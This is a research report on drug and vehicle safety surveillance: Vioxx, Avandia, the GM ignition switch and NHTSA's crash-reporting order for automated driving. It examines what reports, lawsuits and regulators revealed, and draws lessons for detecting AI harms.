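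After VIGOR, Graham began a nearly three-year study of patient records with Kaiser Permanente in California. By August 2004 it showed that heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths were 3.7 times as likely on high-dose Vioxx as on its main competitor, Celebrex, and 1.5 times as likely on the low dose. By Graham's account, managers pressed him to soften his conclusions, and one called the study "a scientific rumor" at a meeting on September 22. Merck withdrew Vioxx eight days later. Its decision followed APPROVe, a trial of whether Vioxx could prevent colon polyps. *Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004) reports that 3.5% of Vioxx users in the trial had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% on placebo.

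A few patients had sued by the autumn of 2001, but most claims came after the withdrawal. By January 2007 Merck faced nearly 30,000 claims, according to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Hines and colleagues, 2007). Merck fought the cases one at a time. It lost the first to Carol Ernst, the widow of a Texas man, and then won four of five federal trials and seven of 11 state trials, Chemistry World reports. It announced a $4.85 billion settlement on November 9, 2007.

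### Why side-effect reports showed so little

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100 patients of a certain age has a heart attack each year and that a drug doubles the risk. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug would see one heart attack a year instead of one every two years, and would have no reason to blame the pills. Now suppose that a second drug multiplies by 20 the risk of a liver disease that normally strikes one person in 100,000 a year. If 100,000 people take each drug for a year, the results are:

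| | Heart attack | Rare liver disease |
|---|---|---|
| Cases expected without the drug | 1,000 | 1 |
| Cases with the drug | 2,000 | 20 |
| Extra cases | 1,000 | 19 |
| Share of cases that the drug caused | 50% | 95% |

The first drug, which causes heart attacks, does about 50 times as much damage as the second, which causes liver disease. But a doctor who blamed the first drug for a particular heart attack would be wrong half the time, while a doctor who blamed the second for a case of liver disease would nearly always be right. Drazen similarly contrasts rare reactions, which reporting systems can detect, with heart attacks and strokes, which matter more to public health but are much harder to detect. Vioxx's harm was harder still to detect because the diseases doctors prescribed it for, such as arthritis, are themselves risk factors for heart trouble, as Patadia and colleagues note.

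Researchers have since searched old reports for a signal, and they disagree about when one appeared. Patadia and colleagues used the World Health Organization's database, which pools reports from more than 100 countries. On their measure of disproportionality, the association between Vioxx and heart attacks crossed the alarm threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug was withdrawn. The database eventually held 2,422 reports of heart attacks with Vioxx, and about 93% described heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported after it. Patadia and colleagues suspect that publicity, and possibly lawyers, prompted the late reports.

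That date may be too late, because the search used only three narrow medical terms and left out the plain "myocardial infarction". *Was the thrombotic risk of rofecoxib predictible from the French Pharmacovigilance Database* (Sommet, Grolleau and colleagues, 2008) reports that another team searched the same database in 2001 and found more heart attack reports for Vioxx than expected. The 2008 study itself found a signal in French reports by the end of 2001, with a reporting odds ratio of 4.2 for serious clots (95% confidence interval 1.97 to 8.61). However, it dated each report by when the patient fell ill and included everything that reached the database by the end of 2006, so an analyst in 2001 might not have had the reports behind this result. The study also had only 27 reports of clots in Vioxx users from more than six years. British reports showed no clear excess, and Canadian officials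 could draw no conclusion from theirs.

Searches of medical records did better than reports. In European records, Patadia and colleagues found the link in data from the third quarter of 2000. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, tested two methods on records from British family doctors. Comparing patients with themselves at earlier times revealed the extra heart attacks, strokes and heart failure with two years of data, while comparing them with similar patients who had stayed well required three years of data.

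Simple counts of heart attack admissions also rose while Vioxx was on sale. *The Tell-Tale Heart* (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007) applied an alarm rule to these admissions at two Boston hospitals, set to give one false alarm every 50 months on average. The alarm went off in January 2000, eight months after Vioxx came on sale, and admissions returned to normal within about a month of the drug's withdrawal. The timing is striking, but the counts did not show which patients had taken Vioxx, and two hospitals in one city are a small sample. All of these researchers also had the benefit of hindsight, because they knew which drug and which harm to look for.

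### How many people Vioxx harmed

The estimates vary widely because nobody could count the victims directly. Each one multiplies the amount of use by the normal rate of heart attacks and by the increase in risk:

extra cases = years of use × normal yearly rate × (relative risk − 1).

The best-known estimate of Vioxx's harm in the United States, 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease, comes from *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), the published version of Graham's study. The study used relative risks from Merck's own trials (5 for the high dose and 2 for the standard dose) and normal rates of 7.9 to 12.4 cases per 1,000 people a year. High-dose tablets made up 17.6% of the 106.7 million prescriptions. With that mix of doses, Vioxx would add about 12 cases per 1,000 years of use at the lower normal rate and 19 at the higher one. The published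 range therefore implies roughly 7.3 million years of use.

In an earlier FDA memo, Graham had calculated a much lower figure of 27,785 cases between 1999 and 2003. That estimate was based on 92.8 million prescriptions, according to PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004). The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that Graham called it extremely conservative and preferred the higher range, which his FDA superior disputed at the Senate hearing.

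The high-dose relative risk of 5 comes from VIGOR, which compared Vioxx with naproxen, so it is too high if naproxen prevented even a few heart attacks. The Kaiser study compared Vioxx with Celebrex, which a later trial also linked to heart attacks, so its ratios may be too low.

### Avandia

The events that led to the Avandia warning began with a lawsuit over a different drug. In June 2004, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), accusing it of concealing results from trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children and adolescents. The settlement that year required GSK to post its trial results on a public website (Medical Xpress, 2010). Those results covered its other drugs too, including Avandia (rosiglitazone), which had been on sale since 1999.

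Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, combined trials that were each too small to measure Avandia's heart risk. They screened 116 trials and pooled the 42 that met their criteria and had recorded at least one heart attack or cardiovascular death. Of the 42, 35 came from GSK's website, and 26 of those had never appeared in a journal. The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on Avandia (odds ratio 1.43, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). For cardiovascular death, the odds ratio was 1.64, with an interval of 0.98 to 2.74 that just included no effect. The paper came out on May 21, 2007, and the same month the FDA advised patients to talk to their doctors about the risk.

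The result was fragile because it rested on few heart attacks. There were 86 among 15,560 patients on Avandia (0.55%) and 72 among 12,283 on other treatments (0.59%), so Avandia looks slightly safer in the raw totals. The odds ratio points the other way because Nissen and Wolski compared patients within each trial before combining the trials. This is the right method, since the trials differed in length and in how they divided their patients. One large trial, ADOPT, had almost twice as many patients on other drugs as on Avandia, which inflates the total for other treatments. Nissen and Wolski acknowledged that reclassifying a small number of events could have changed the result. They also had only summaries, so they could not check individual diagnoses.

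Later work weakened the finding. In 2007, George Diamond, Leon Bax and Sanjay Kaul reanalysed the data with different corrections for trials that had few or no events, and got lower odds ratios that were not statistically significant. *Rosiglitazone Revisited* (Nissen and Wolski, 2010) added trials published through February 2010. The odds ratio for heart attack fell to 1.28, which was still barely significant, and the excess of cardiovascular deaths almost disappeared.

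Regulators acted on the suspicion in September 2010, when the FDA sharply restricted Avandia and the EMA recommended suspending its sale in Europe. Researchers at Duke University then re-examined data from RECORD, a large trial of the drug, and found no higher risk of heart attack than with standard diabetes treatments. The FDA began lifting its restrictions in November 2013. It remains uncertain whether Avandia causes heart attacks, so the 2007 analysis is better described as a signal than as the discovery of a harm.

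### Do lawsuits reveal what regulators miss?

Four months before the Avandia paper, Kesselheim and Avorn argued in *The Role of Litigation in Defining Drug Risks* that lawsuits help reveal the risks of drugs. The FDA had little power to demand new studies once it had approved a drug, and doctors learned about side effects largely from what manufacturers chose to publish. Discovery can bring out what manufacturers did not publish, and the prospect of heavy damages may lead other companies to disclose problems earlier. Kesselheim and Avorn wrote that lawyers and their clients often end up as "drug safety researchers of last resort". They examined eight drugs and concluded that litigation had added to what was known about each.

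Some of their examples show failures that no number of reports could have revealed. Bayer had received reports suggesting that its cholesterol drug Baycol caused severe muscle breakdown ten times as often as similar drugs, but it did not process all of them. In a memo disclosed in litigation, an official wrote of bad news for the FDA that "if we don't have it, we can't give it to them". Merck's critics also found that the published report of VIGOR had left out some heart attacks, which became known through a subpoena. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* describes an internal Merck analysis from April 2001, also disclosed in litigation, that showed significantly more deaths among Vioxx users in two Alzheimer's trials. Merck did not promptly give the analysis to the FDA or publish it.

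The dates give less support to the idea that lawsuits find harms first. The subpoena exposed the missing VIGOR heart attacks five years after publication, when Vioxx was already off the market. Studies had linked the antipsychotic Zyprexa to diabetes before patients sued in early 2003. In 1995, Belgian officials told the FDA about heart valve problems in users of diet drugs, and litigation over the diet drug Redux later revealed that the agency had not followed up. Kesselheim and Avorn also write that an FDA warning about antidepressants followed the action against GSK, but the warning they cite is dated March 22, 2004, more than two months before Spitzer sued.

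Lawsuits sometimes sped up the response to a known problem. Doctors had been publishing cases of unpleasant withdrawal symptoms from Paxil since its approval in 1991. Patients sued in August 2001 over advertisements that called the drug non-habit-forming, and three months later GSK revised the label at the FDA's direction. Kesselheim and Avorn caution against crediting the courts alone, since new trials and clinical experience were accumulating at the same time.

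Lawsuits can also allege a harm that doesn't exist. Kesselheim and Avorn themselves give the example of Bendectin, a nausea drug that was probably safe. Its manufacturer withdrew it after lawsuits based on poor science blamed it for birth defects. Weak claims can enter the reporting system too, and the lawyers' reports about isotretinoin may be an example. Krumholz and colleagues, who urged researchers to learn from the Vioxx documents, also had an interest to declare, because they had seen the documents while working for plaintiffs.

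Avandia supports Kesselheim and Avorn's argument better than most of their own examples do, although they could not have known about it. The Paxil settlement gave outsiders access to trial results, and two outside researchers found the heart risk by pooling them. This did not require an Avandia patient to sue or a lawyer to suspect heart problems. GSK had pooled its own trials earlier and reported a 31% increase in risk to the FDA in August 2006, nine months before the public was warned.

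### Harms that are common anyway

A high background rate also makes it harder to prove causation in court, where a plaintiff usually has to show that the drug more likely than not caused the injury. If a drug multiplies the risk by 1.5, as Graham found for low-dose Vioxx, it causes only one in three of its users' heart attacks, and nobody can tell which ones. This may partly explain why Merck won most of its trials even though Vioxx was dangerous.

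The evidence that settled the question about Vioxx came from comparing people who took it with similar people who did not. Reports cover only people who took the drug, fell ill, and had doctors who linked the illness to the drug, so collecting more reports in one place would not supply that comparison.

Many failures of AI models would be hard to detect for the same reason. Programmers wrote insecure code before they had AI assistants, students misunderstood their textbooks, and some chatbot users in distress would have been in distress without a chatbot. If a model made any of these 20% more common, most of the people affected would have been affected anyway, and few would think to report the model. Developers can measure such an increase more easily than drug companies can, because they can give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a model and compare the results, much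 as APPROVe compared Vioxx with placebo. Access to these comparisons would help a reporting body detect a common harm early.

### The five dates for Vioxx and Avandia

The first date is approximate for both drugs because nobody can confidently attribute an individual heart attack to either one. The second date refers to side-effect reports, and for Vioxx it depends on whose search one accepts.

| | Vioxx | Avandia |
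|---|---|---|
| First known event | Before approval in May 1999, in a Merck trial with nearly seven times as many heart attacks on low-dose Vioxx | Unknown; the pooled trials include some from before approval in 1999 |
| Enough reports held | Between 2001 and the last quarter of 2004 | Not established; the FDA had GSK's pooled trial analysis by August 2006 |
| The body acts | FDA meeting in February 2001 and label change in April 2002, both prompted by VIGOR | FDA advice to patients in May 2007, prompted by Nissen and Wolski |
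| First lawsuit | By autumn 2001; most claims followed the withdrawal in September 2004 | 2007, after Nissen and Wolski's paper |
| Pattern public through a lawsuit | 2005, through subpoenaed trial data; VIGOR had made it public in November 2000 | May 2007, through trial results that GSK posted under the Paxil settlement |

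## The General Motors ignition switch: complaints on file, cause found in a lawsuit

Drivers of certain General Motors (GM) cars could tell what had gone wrong much more easily than Vioxx patients could, because the engine cut out when a knee brushed the key ring. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), received complaints describing this from 2003 onward but never investigated the ignition switch. GM recalled the first cars in February 2014, more than nine months after a lawyer for one victim's parents showed that the company had quietly changed the switch.

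### A switch that turned too easily

A small spring-loaded plunger in the switch held the key in the "run" position. GM specified that turning the key from there to "accessory", which shuts off the engine, should take at least 15 newton-centimeters of torque, or turning force. The supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that early versions fell short, and the GM engineer in charge approved the switch anyway. GM admitted this in a statement of facts attached to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Verified Complaint* (2015). McSwain Engineering (2014), a forensic firm, measured 9.24 newton-centimeters in a switch from 2005 and 17.57 in a later replacement part.

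A bump from the driver's knee could therefore shut off the engine at highway speed, along with the power steering and power brakes. It also cut power to the module that triggers the airbags, so they would not deploy if the stall led to a crash.

GM put the switch into the Saturn Ion, which went on sale in 2002, and then into the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models. Customers, employees and car reviewers soon noticed the cars stalling. In June 2005 GM acknowledged publicly that a driver could cut the engine by bumping the key, but told a newspaper it did not consider this a safety issue. It also rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

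GM later hired a former federal prosecutor, Valukas, to explain the delay. In *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), he told senators that the engineers who studied the stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to the accessory position would disable the airbags, so they debated whether each possible repair was worth its cost. Valukas's law firm also represented GM in its settlement with prosecutors, and the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, dismissed his findings as a whitewash in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014). But his account of the engineering matches the facts GM admitted.

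### What the regulator had on file

NHTSA's defects office receives complaints from vehicle owners. Under the TREAD Act of 2000, manufacturers must also send it early warning data every quarter. The data include every claim of death or injury, documents on particular failures, and counts of complaints, warranty claims and property damage claims. NHTSA also has investigators examine selected crashes in detail.

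*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, later examined these files. From January 2003 until the recall, NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the recalled cars. GM sent it about 15,600 field reports on technical problems and about 2,000 reports of death or injury claims. These totals cover every kind of problem with those cars, and most of the reports may have been unrelated to the switch.

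Some complaints, however, described the defect precisely. In September 2003 an Ion driver complained that the engine had shut off three times when a knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour. In June 2005 a Cobalt owner sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM, in which she wrote, "This is a safety/recall issue if there ever was one." Her car had also shut off three times, and the dealer's service manager had turned the switch by hitting her keychain with his knee.

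A state trooper connected such complaints with the airbags in February 2007. Two teenagers had died in Wisconsin the previous October when a Cobalt hit trees and its airbags did not deploy. The trooper found that the key had apparently been in the accessory position. He searched NHTSA's website, found five complaints about Cobalt ignitions turning off, and concluded that the key had probably turned and disabled the airbags. An Indiana University team investigating the crash for NHTSA also searched the agency's database and found at least six complaints, according to the Lincoln Daily News. The team's report reached NHTSA's defects office in April 2007, and GM sent the office the trooper's report that June.

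The trooper made this connection without hindsight. He had an advantage over the agency's complaint readers because he started from a wrecked car and knew which words to search for.

### How coding split the pattern

Anyone searching for the fault would have had to check several categories. GM assigned most of the codes below, and NHTSA's contractors assigned those for the 2003 complaint.

| Document | What it described | Category |
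|---|---|---|
| Owner's complaint, September 2003 | Engine shut off when the driver's knee hit the keys | "Unknown or Other" and headlight switch |
| GM employee's report, March 2005 | Cobalt stalled on a highway after a knee hit the key holder | Engine and engine cooling |
| GM bulletin to dealers, October 2006 | Key turned inadvertently and electrical systems lost power | Steering |
| GM employee's report, May 2007 | Ignition turned off when a knee hit the key ring | Electrical |
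| GM's report of the Wisconsin deaths | Key in accessory position, airbags did not deploy | None of the listed systems |

The early warning rules offered 24 codes for vehicles that can have more than 15,000 components. None was for ignition switches, as the Center for Auto Safety pointed out. NHTSA did not give manufacturers detailed guidance on choosing among the codes, even when one asked.

Better coding would have helped only partly, because stalling and airbag failure would still have been separate problems. NHTSA's screeners specialized in particular vehicle systems. In 2010 one of them reviewed an investigation of a fatal Cobalt crash in which the key had been in the accessory position. He told the auditors that he did not remember the report but would have noted only problems in his own area, which was engines, power trains and speed control. EMA's practice of combining similar medical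 terms would not have solved this either, because a stall and a failed airbag are not similar, and linking them required someone to suspect that one caused the other.

GM also chose its words with the regulator in mind. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a February 2005 notice to dealers that mentioned a potential "stall". The bulletin that replaced it later that year omitted the word because a senior manager had ordered it left out to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, as GM admitted to the U.S. Attorney's Office. A dealer who searched the bulletins for "stall" would not have found this bulletin, and only about 430 customers received the key insert it recommended between 2005 and 2014. NHTSA staff said that some other manufacturers similarly wrote "strange odor" in field reports to avoid categorizing an incident as a fire.

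### Two proposals that went nowhere

In March 2007 an NHTSA analyst used the early warning data to flag a trend of airbags failing to deploy in Cobalts. The agency asked GM about it that spring, and GM then had an engineer start a list of such crashes.

In September 2007 an NHTSA screener proposed a formal investigation of airbag failures in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. A panel declined the proposal in November and recorded no reason. Staff later told the inspector general that the panel had attributed the failures to drivers not wearing seatbelts and cars leaving the road, an explanation that reflected a misunderstanding of how the airbags worked. NHTSA's head of enforcement, who had missed the meeting, wrote that the proposal looked like "one we want to jump on". The office assigned the screener to keep watching for new cases, but he left in 2008 and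 nobody took over.

An airbag investigator had also argued against the proposal because airbag complaints were about as frequent for the Cobalt and Ion as for similar cars. In 2010 a screener considered reviving it after new complaints came in. The investigator updated his analysis and found that the complaint rate was falling, so the screener dropped the idea.

NHTSA could calculate such a rate, since it knew how many cars manufacturers had made. But the rate was misleading because it combined airbag failures from every cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each have 30 reports of failed airbags per 100,000 cars. In the first model the failures have assorted causes, while in the second, ten of the 30 happened with the key in the accessory position. The equal rates would hide this difference. To find it, an analyst would have to compare how often the key was out of position,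 and the crash recorders in Cobalts stored the key's position.

Counts of severe outcomes were more informative than complaint counts. In 2011 NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems. The Cobalt ranked 15th for complaints but fourth for fatal incidents and second for injuries. NHTSA still did not open an investigation.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) concluded that the agency had enough information to identify a potential defect as early as 2007. HeraldNet's *House panel*, which covers the same findings, reports that NHTSA investigators said they had not known about GM's bulletin until after the recall, although the Indiana University report cited it.

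### Who was reading the reports

By the time of the 2015 audit, one employee was the first to read every complaint. In 2014 NHTSA received nearly 78,000, or about 330 per working day, and he spent roughly half his time on other duties. If he worked an eight-hour day, he had about 44 seconds for each complaint. He passed around 10% to eight more specialized screeners. Between early 2013 and the recall, he passed on only 27 of the 926 complaints about the GM cars, or 3%. Eleven of the 27 alleged that front airbags had failed, but the specialists found "no actionable trend" or "minimal hazard" and did not pursue them.

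The complaints were often hard to use. The person who read them first estimated that 50% to 75% named the wrong part and that about a quarter had too little detail to show whether there was a safety problem. The three screeners assigned to airbags had no training in airbags, and the staff who interpreted the statistical tests had no background in statistics. NHTSA also had not worked out what its test results should look like without a defect, so it could not tell a real trend from chance.

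NHTSA also missed reports because in 2012 GM began sending most of its documents as .docx files, which the agency's screening program could not read. Before the recall, staff had reviewed one of the 13 airbag field reports that the auditors thought might relate to the switch. They noticed the file problem only after the recall.

NHTSA also did little to check whether manufacturers were reporting everything. It had the power to inspect their records but had never used it, and the director of its defects office said the agency relied on an "honor system". One manufacturer, which the auditors did not name, failed to report about 1,700 death and injury claims. NHTSA staff had asked the company about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company disclosed the omission in October 2014.

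These staffing figures describe the office several years after the 2007 decision, so they explain that decision only indirectly. The audit also focused on one notorious failure and did not estimate how many defects NHTSA catches. In its reply, the agency cited 1,060 investigations and 1,889 recalls over the previous decade, handled by 28 screeners, analysts and investigators, but it accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations. In a follow-up on earlier recommendations, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found that NHTSA had written a training plan but had not carried it out.

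### The Melton lawsuit

Brooke Melton, 29, died in Georgia in March 2010 when her 2005 Cobalt crashed. Her parents sued GM. Their lawyer, Lance Cooper, first suspected the power steering, he told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Then the car's crash recorder showed that the key had been in the accessory position and that the engine had stopped three to four seconds before the crash.

Cooper could now use discovery to ask about the switch. He had learned of GM's 2005 bulletin and demanded related documents, including any on design changes. GM denied making any change that would affect the torque. But Mark Hood, the Florida engineer in NSPE's *Florida PE Helps Solve GM Ignition Switch Mystery* (2014), compared the switch from Melton's car with later ones and found that they differed.

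On April 29, 2013, Cooper deposed the GM engineer responsible for the switch, questioning him under oath before trial. Cooper showed him X-ray photographs of the two versions. The plunger in Melton's switch was much shorter, so it held the key less firmly. The engineer denied knowing of any change that would explain this. The next day, the engineer took apart two switches himself and saw the difference. He recalls telling his boss and another supervisor, who advised him to let the legal department handle it.

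The engineer had in fact approved a longer plunger in April 2006 and directed that the part keep its old number. The change made new cars safer but did not fix cars already on the road, and the unchanged part number confused people who later studied the crashes. GM's investigators saw that airbag failures were concentrated in Cobalts from before the 2008 model year, but the records showed the same switch in older and newer cars.

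Prosecutors described keeping the old part number as a breach of accepted GM practice, but it may not have been unusual in the industry. The head of Delphi, which supplied the switch, testified that only 40% of the changes carmakers requested in one year came with a new part number, according to WardsAuto's *GM, Delphi Testify on Ignition Switch; Industry Issue May Exist*. An AI developer can similarly update a model without changing its public name, so reports from before and after the update would appear to concern the same product.

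GM had evidence of the danger before the lawsuit revealed it. In March 2012 some of its engineers visited a salvage yard, noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned, and bought fishing scales from a tackle shop to measure the force needed to turn it. The next day one of them told his boss that the switch was probably why the airbags were failing. More precise measurements in May confirmed that most of the older switches were too weak.

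Injury claims had prompted that work, however. GM's lawyers had noticed a recurring "anomaly" in cases where airbags failed, and in July 2011 they called a meeting and pressed the company's safety investigators to look into it. There, the engineer who had been keeping the list since NHTSA's 2007 inquiry showed photographs of three serious crashes. NHTSA's inquiry had therefore contributed to the discovery, although the agency had stopped pursuing the matter.

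The Melton case revealed why only the older cars were affected, but it also slowed GM down. The company hired an outside expert for the lawsuit, and its safety investigator understood that he should wait for the results. A 23-year-old man died in Quebec in June 2013 when his 2007 Cobalt left the road and the driver's airbag did not deploy. By July, the expert had confirmed that the plungers differed. GM's outside lawyers warned that a jury would find the switch defective, and the company settled with the Meltons for $5 million at the end of August. In October the supplier produced documents showing who had approved the change, and GM moved the matter into its formal recall process in November.

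### The recall and the deaths

GM notified NHTSA of the recall on February 7, 2014. The recall initially covered about 700,000 cars and left out the Ion, which had the same switch. After criticism in the press, GM expanded it, and the total reached 2.6 million cars, according to PBS's *Safety agency mishandled GM recall, House panel says* (2014). The inspector general's figure is 8.7 million, probably because it includes later recalls over other ignition switches.

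By June 12, 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) put the totals that September at 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries. GM acknowledged only 15 deaths, all in crashes where the switch may have contributed to the failure of a front airbag. The Center for Auto Safety objected that treating the fault as an airbag defect reduced the number of recognized victims, since a stall can kill without an airbag failure. It cited a mother and her four-year-old daughter who were swept off the road by rising water in 2004 after their Ion stalled.

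GM agreed in September 2015 to pay $900 million to end the criminal case. It admitted that some of its staff had known by about spring 2012 that the switch was a safety defect. The law required the company to tell NHTSA within five working days, and GM missed that deadline by about 20 months.

### What settlements and court secrecy hide

GM's lawyers saw claims from across the country, while each family that sued knew mainly about its own crash. According to ACC Docket, a publication for in-house lawyers, some of GM's lawyers believed it was their job to spot trends that suggested a safety problem. In July 2012 a newly hired GM attorney asked colleagues why the company had not recalled the Cobalt. They answered that the engineers were still working on a solution.

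Settlements kept this knowledge inside the company. In 2011 a GM engineer explained to the legal staff that the position of the ignition switch had disabled the airbags in a fatal crash in Tennessee. GM settled that case three months later and told neither the public nor NHTSA about the connection. In June 2012, ten months before the deposition in the Melton case, an expert for a woman injured in Virginia blamed the switch in a written report, but that report did not lead to a recall either.

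A settlement usually ends the exchange of evidence, and many require the plaintiff to keep the terms or the documents confidential. A plaintiff who refuses may have to give up a guaranteed payment and risk losing at trial. According to LexisNexis, the Meltons later tried to cancel their settlement, arguing that GM had given them false information and covered up what it knew, and a judge refused GM's request to dismiss the renewed case.

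Protective orders can hide evidence while a case is pending. A judge issues one to restrict what the parties may do with documents they receive in discovery. Companies want these orders to protect trade secrets, and plaintiffs often agree because agreeing gets them the documents sooner. But a lawyer who finds proof of a defect may be unable to show it to a regulator, or to another lawyer with a similar case, unless the order allows sharing.

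Reuters reported in 2019 that judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety in about half of the 115 largest product-defect cases consolidated in federal courts over the previous 20 years. That figure doesn't measure how often the sealed evidence would have revealed a danger unknown outside the company.

Plaintiffs cannot obtain some evidence through discovery. GM released Valukas's 325-page report, but a federal judge ruled that the company could withhold his team's interview notes because they were protected legal communications, Courthouse News reported.

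A customer who accepts an arbitration clause agrees to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The arbitrator normally holds closed hearings and allows less exchange of documents than a judge would. In 2011 the US Supreme Court let companies use these clauses to block class actions, in which many customers sue together. The clauses matter less when a product injures someone who never signed the contract, such as a passenger or a pedestrian. If such a clause had bound the Meltons, Cooper might still have obtained the X-rays, but he would have had less power to demand GM's records and could not have threatened the company with a public trial.

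### The five dates for the ignition switch

NHTSA held reports linking the switch to failed airbags nearly seven years before the recall. Lawsuits over fatal crashes began in 2006, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*, but the plaintiffs in the Virginia case did not identify the switch as the cause until about spring 2012. NHTSA therefore had the reports about five years before the plaintiffs identified the cause, but did not use them.

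| Date | Ignition switch |
|---|---|
| First known event | An owner's complaint in May 2003 that an Ion had stalled on a highway |
| Enough reports held | 2006 for the stalling; April 2007 for its link to the airbags |
| The body acts | NHTSA questioned GM about Cobalt airbags in spring 2007 but never investigated the switch |
| First lawsuit | 2006 over fatal crashes; about spring 2012 for a case that blamed the switch |
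| Pattern public through a lawsuit | February 2014, through the recall that followed the Melton case; newspapers had reported the stalling in 2005 |

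## Automated driving: a mandatory reporting system for machine behavior

In the ignition switch case, NHTSA had only owners' complaints, its own crash investigations and the data that carmakers send under the TREAD Act. In June 2021 it added a stricter rule for cars that partly or wholly drive themselves, Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires companies to report individual crashes within days. The order has been in force for more than five years, long enough to check which patterns its reports revealed and which were found in other ways.

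### What companies must report

The Order covers two kinds of system. A "Level 2" driver assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and controls speed while a human supervises. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's driverless taxis, does all the driving in at least some conditions.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), now in force, requires manufacturers to report a serious crash within five days of learning of it if the vehicle's driving automation was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The 30-second window stops companies from omitting a crash because the automation switched itself off just before impact. A crash is serious if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For automated driving systems, the five-day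 deadline also applies to crashes after which a vehicle needs towing, and companies must report most minor crashes monthly. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day per violation.

A company that hears of a crash through a press story or a lawsuit counts as having learned of it, even if the company has not verified the information. Some mandatory reports may therefore exist only because somebody sued.

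NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may ask it to withhold the version of the automation, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the crash narrative. An outsider would need these details to tell a recurring software fault from a series of unrelated crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how an investigation matched three more deaths to these redacted records.

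The reporting rules have loosened since 2021, when companies had 24 hours to report a serious crash, according to FleetOwner. The 2025 amendment extended this to five days and dropped Level 2 crashes whose only serious result was a tow. A summary by the law firm Sidley, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the reporting duties as significantly eased. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the Order's survival but objected that the new version did little about under-reporting. The Order runs until April 2028. In 2026 NHTSA sought comments on extending and modifying its data collection, and Consumer Reports (2026) responded in May. The government is also developing rules for how autonomous vehicles must behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps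 in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

### Autopilot and parked emergency vehicles

In January 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a vehicle stopped at an emergency scene in Culver City, California. NHTSA knew of 11 such crashes by July 2021 and opened an investigation that August. At least nine of the 11 happened before the Order existed, so mandatory reports did not reveal this pattern. Owner complaints did not reveal it either, since NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) lists zero complaints.

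NHTSA later dropped one crash from the list and added six. Three of the six happened after the investigation opened, and Tesla disclosed two others in response to a direct request. NHTSA received a report of the sixth, a 2020 crash, under the Order in March 2022.

In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the emergency scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In all 11 crashes with more detailed data, the driver's hands were on the wheel, but none of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before the collision. Nine of the 11 cars gave no warning about the driver's attention until the final minute, if at all. These drivers appeared to be meeting Autopilot's requirements without watching the road.

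In October 2021 NHTSA asked Tesla why it had updated Autopilot to recognize emergency vehicles better without issuing a recall, InsideEVs reported. NHTSA upgraded its investigation in June 2022 and eventually reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489 because, for example, the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the other 467 into three groups:

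| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard | 211 |
| Car left a slippery road | 145 |
| Driver switched off the automatic steering by accident, and the car left the road | 111 |

Owner complaints covered only 12 of the 467 crashes, while mandatory and press reports covered 421. Mandatory reporting therefore helped expand the list from 11 crashes to hundreds, and crashes involving emergency vehicles turned out to be a small part of a wider problem. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot took over much of the driving without doing enough to keep drivers attentive. It linked the resulting foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes.

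Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, nearly six years after the Culver City crash, and strengthened driver warnings through a software update. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened a review of whether the update worked.

Mandatory reports alone revealed a later pattern. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) cites them as the only reason for an investigation that began in October 2024. The investigation examined whether FSD detected when its visibility was poor and warned the driver in time. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) moved the case to the more detailed stage that the Autopilot investigation had reached in 2022.

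### Red lights and school buses

The Order covers only crashes, so a car that runs a red light and hits nothing does not trigger a mandatory report. NHTSA had to learn about such behavior from other sources.

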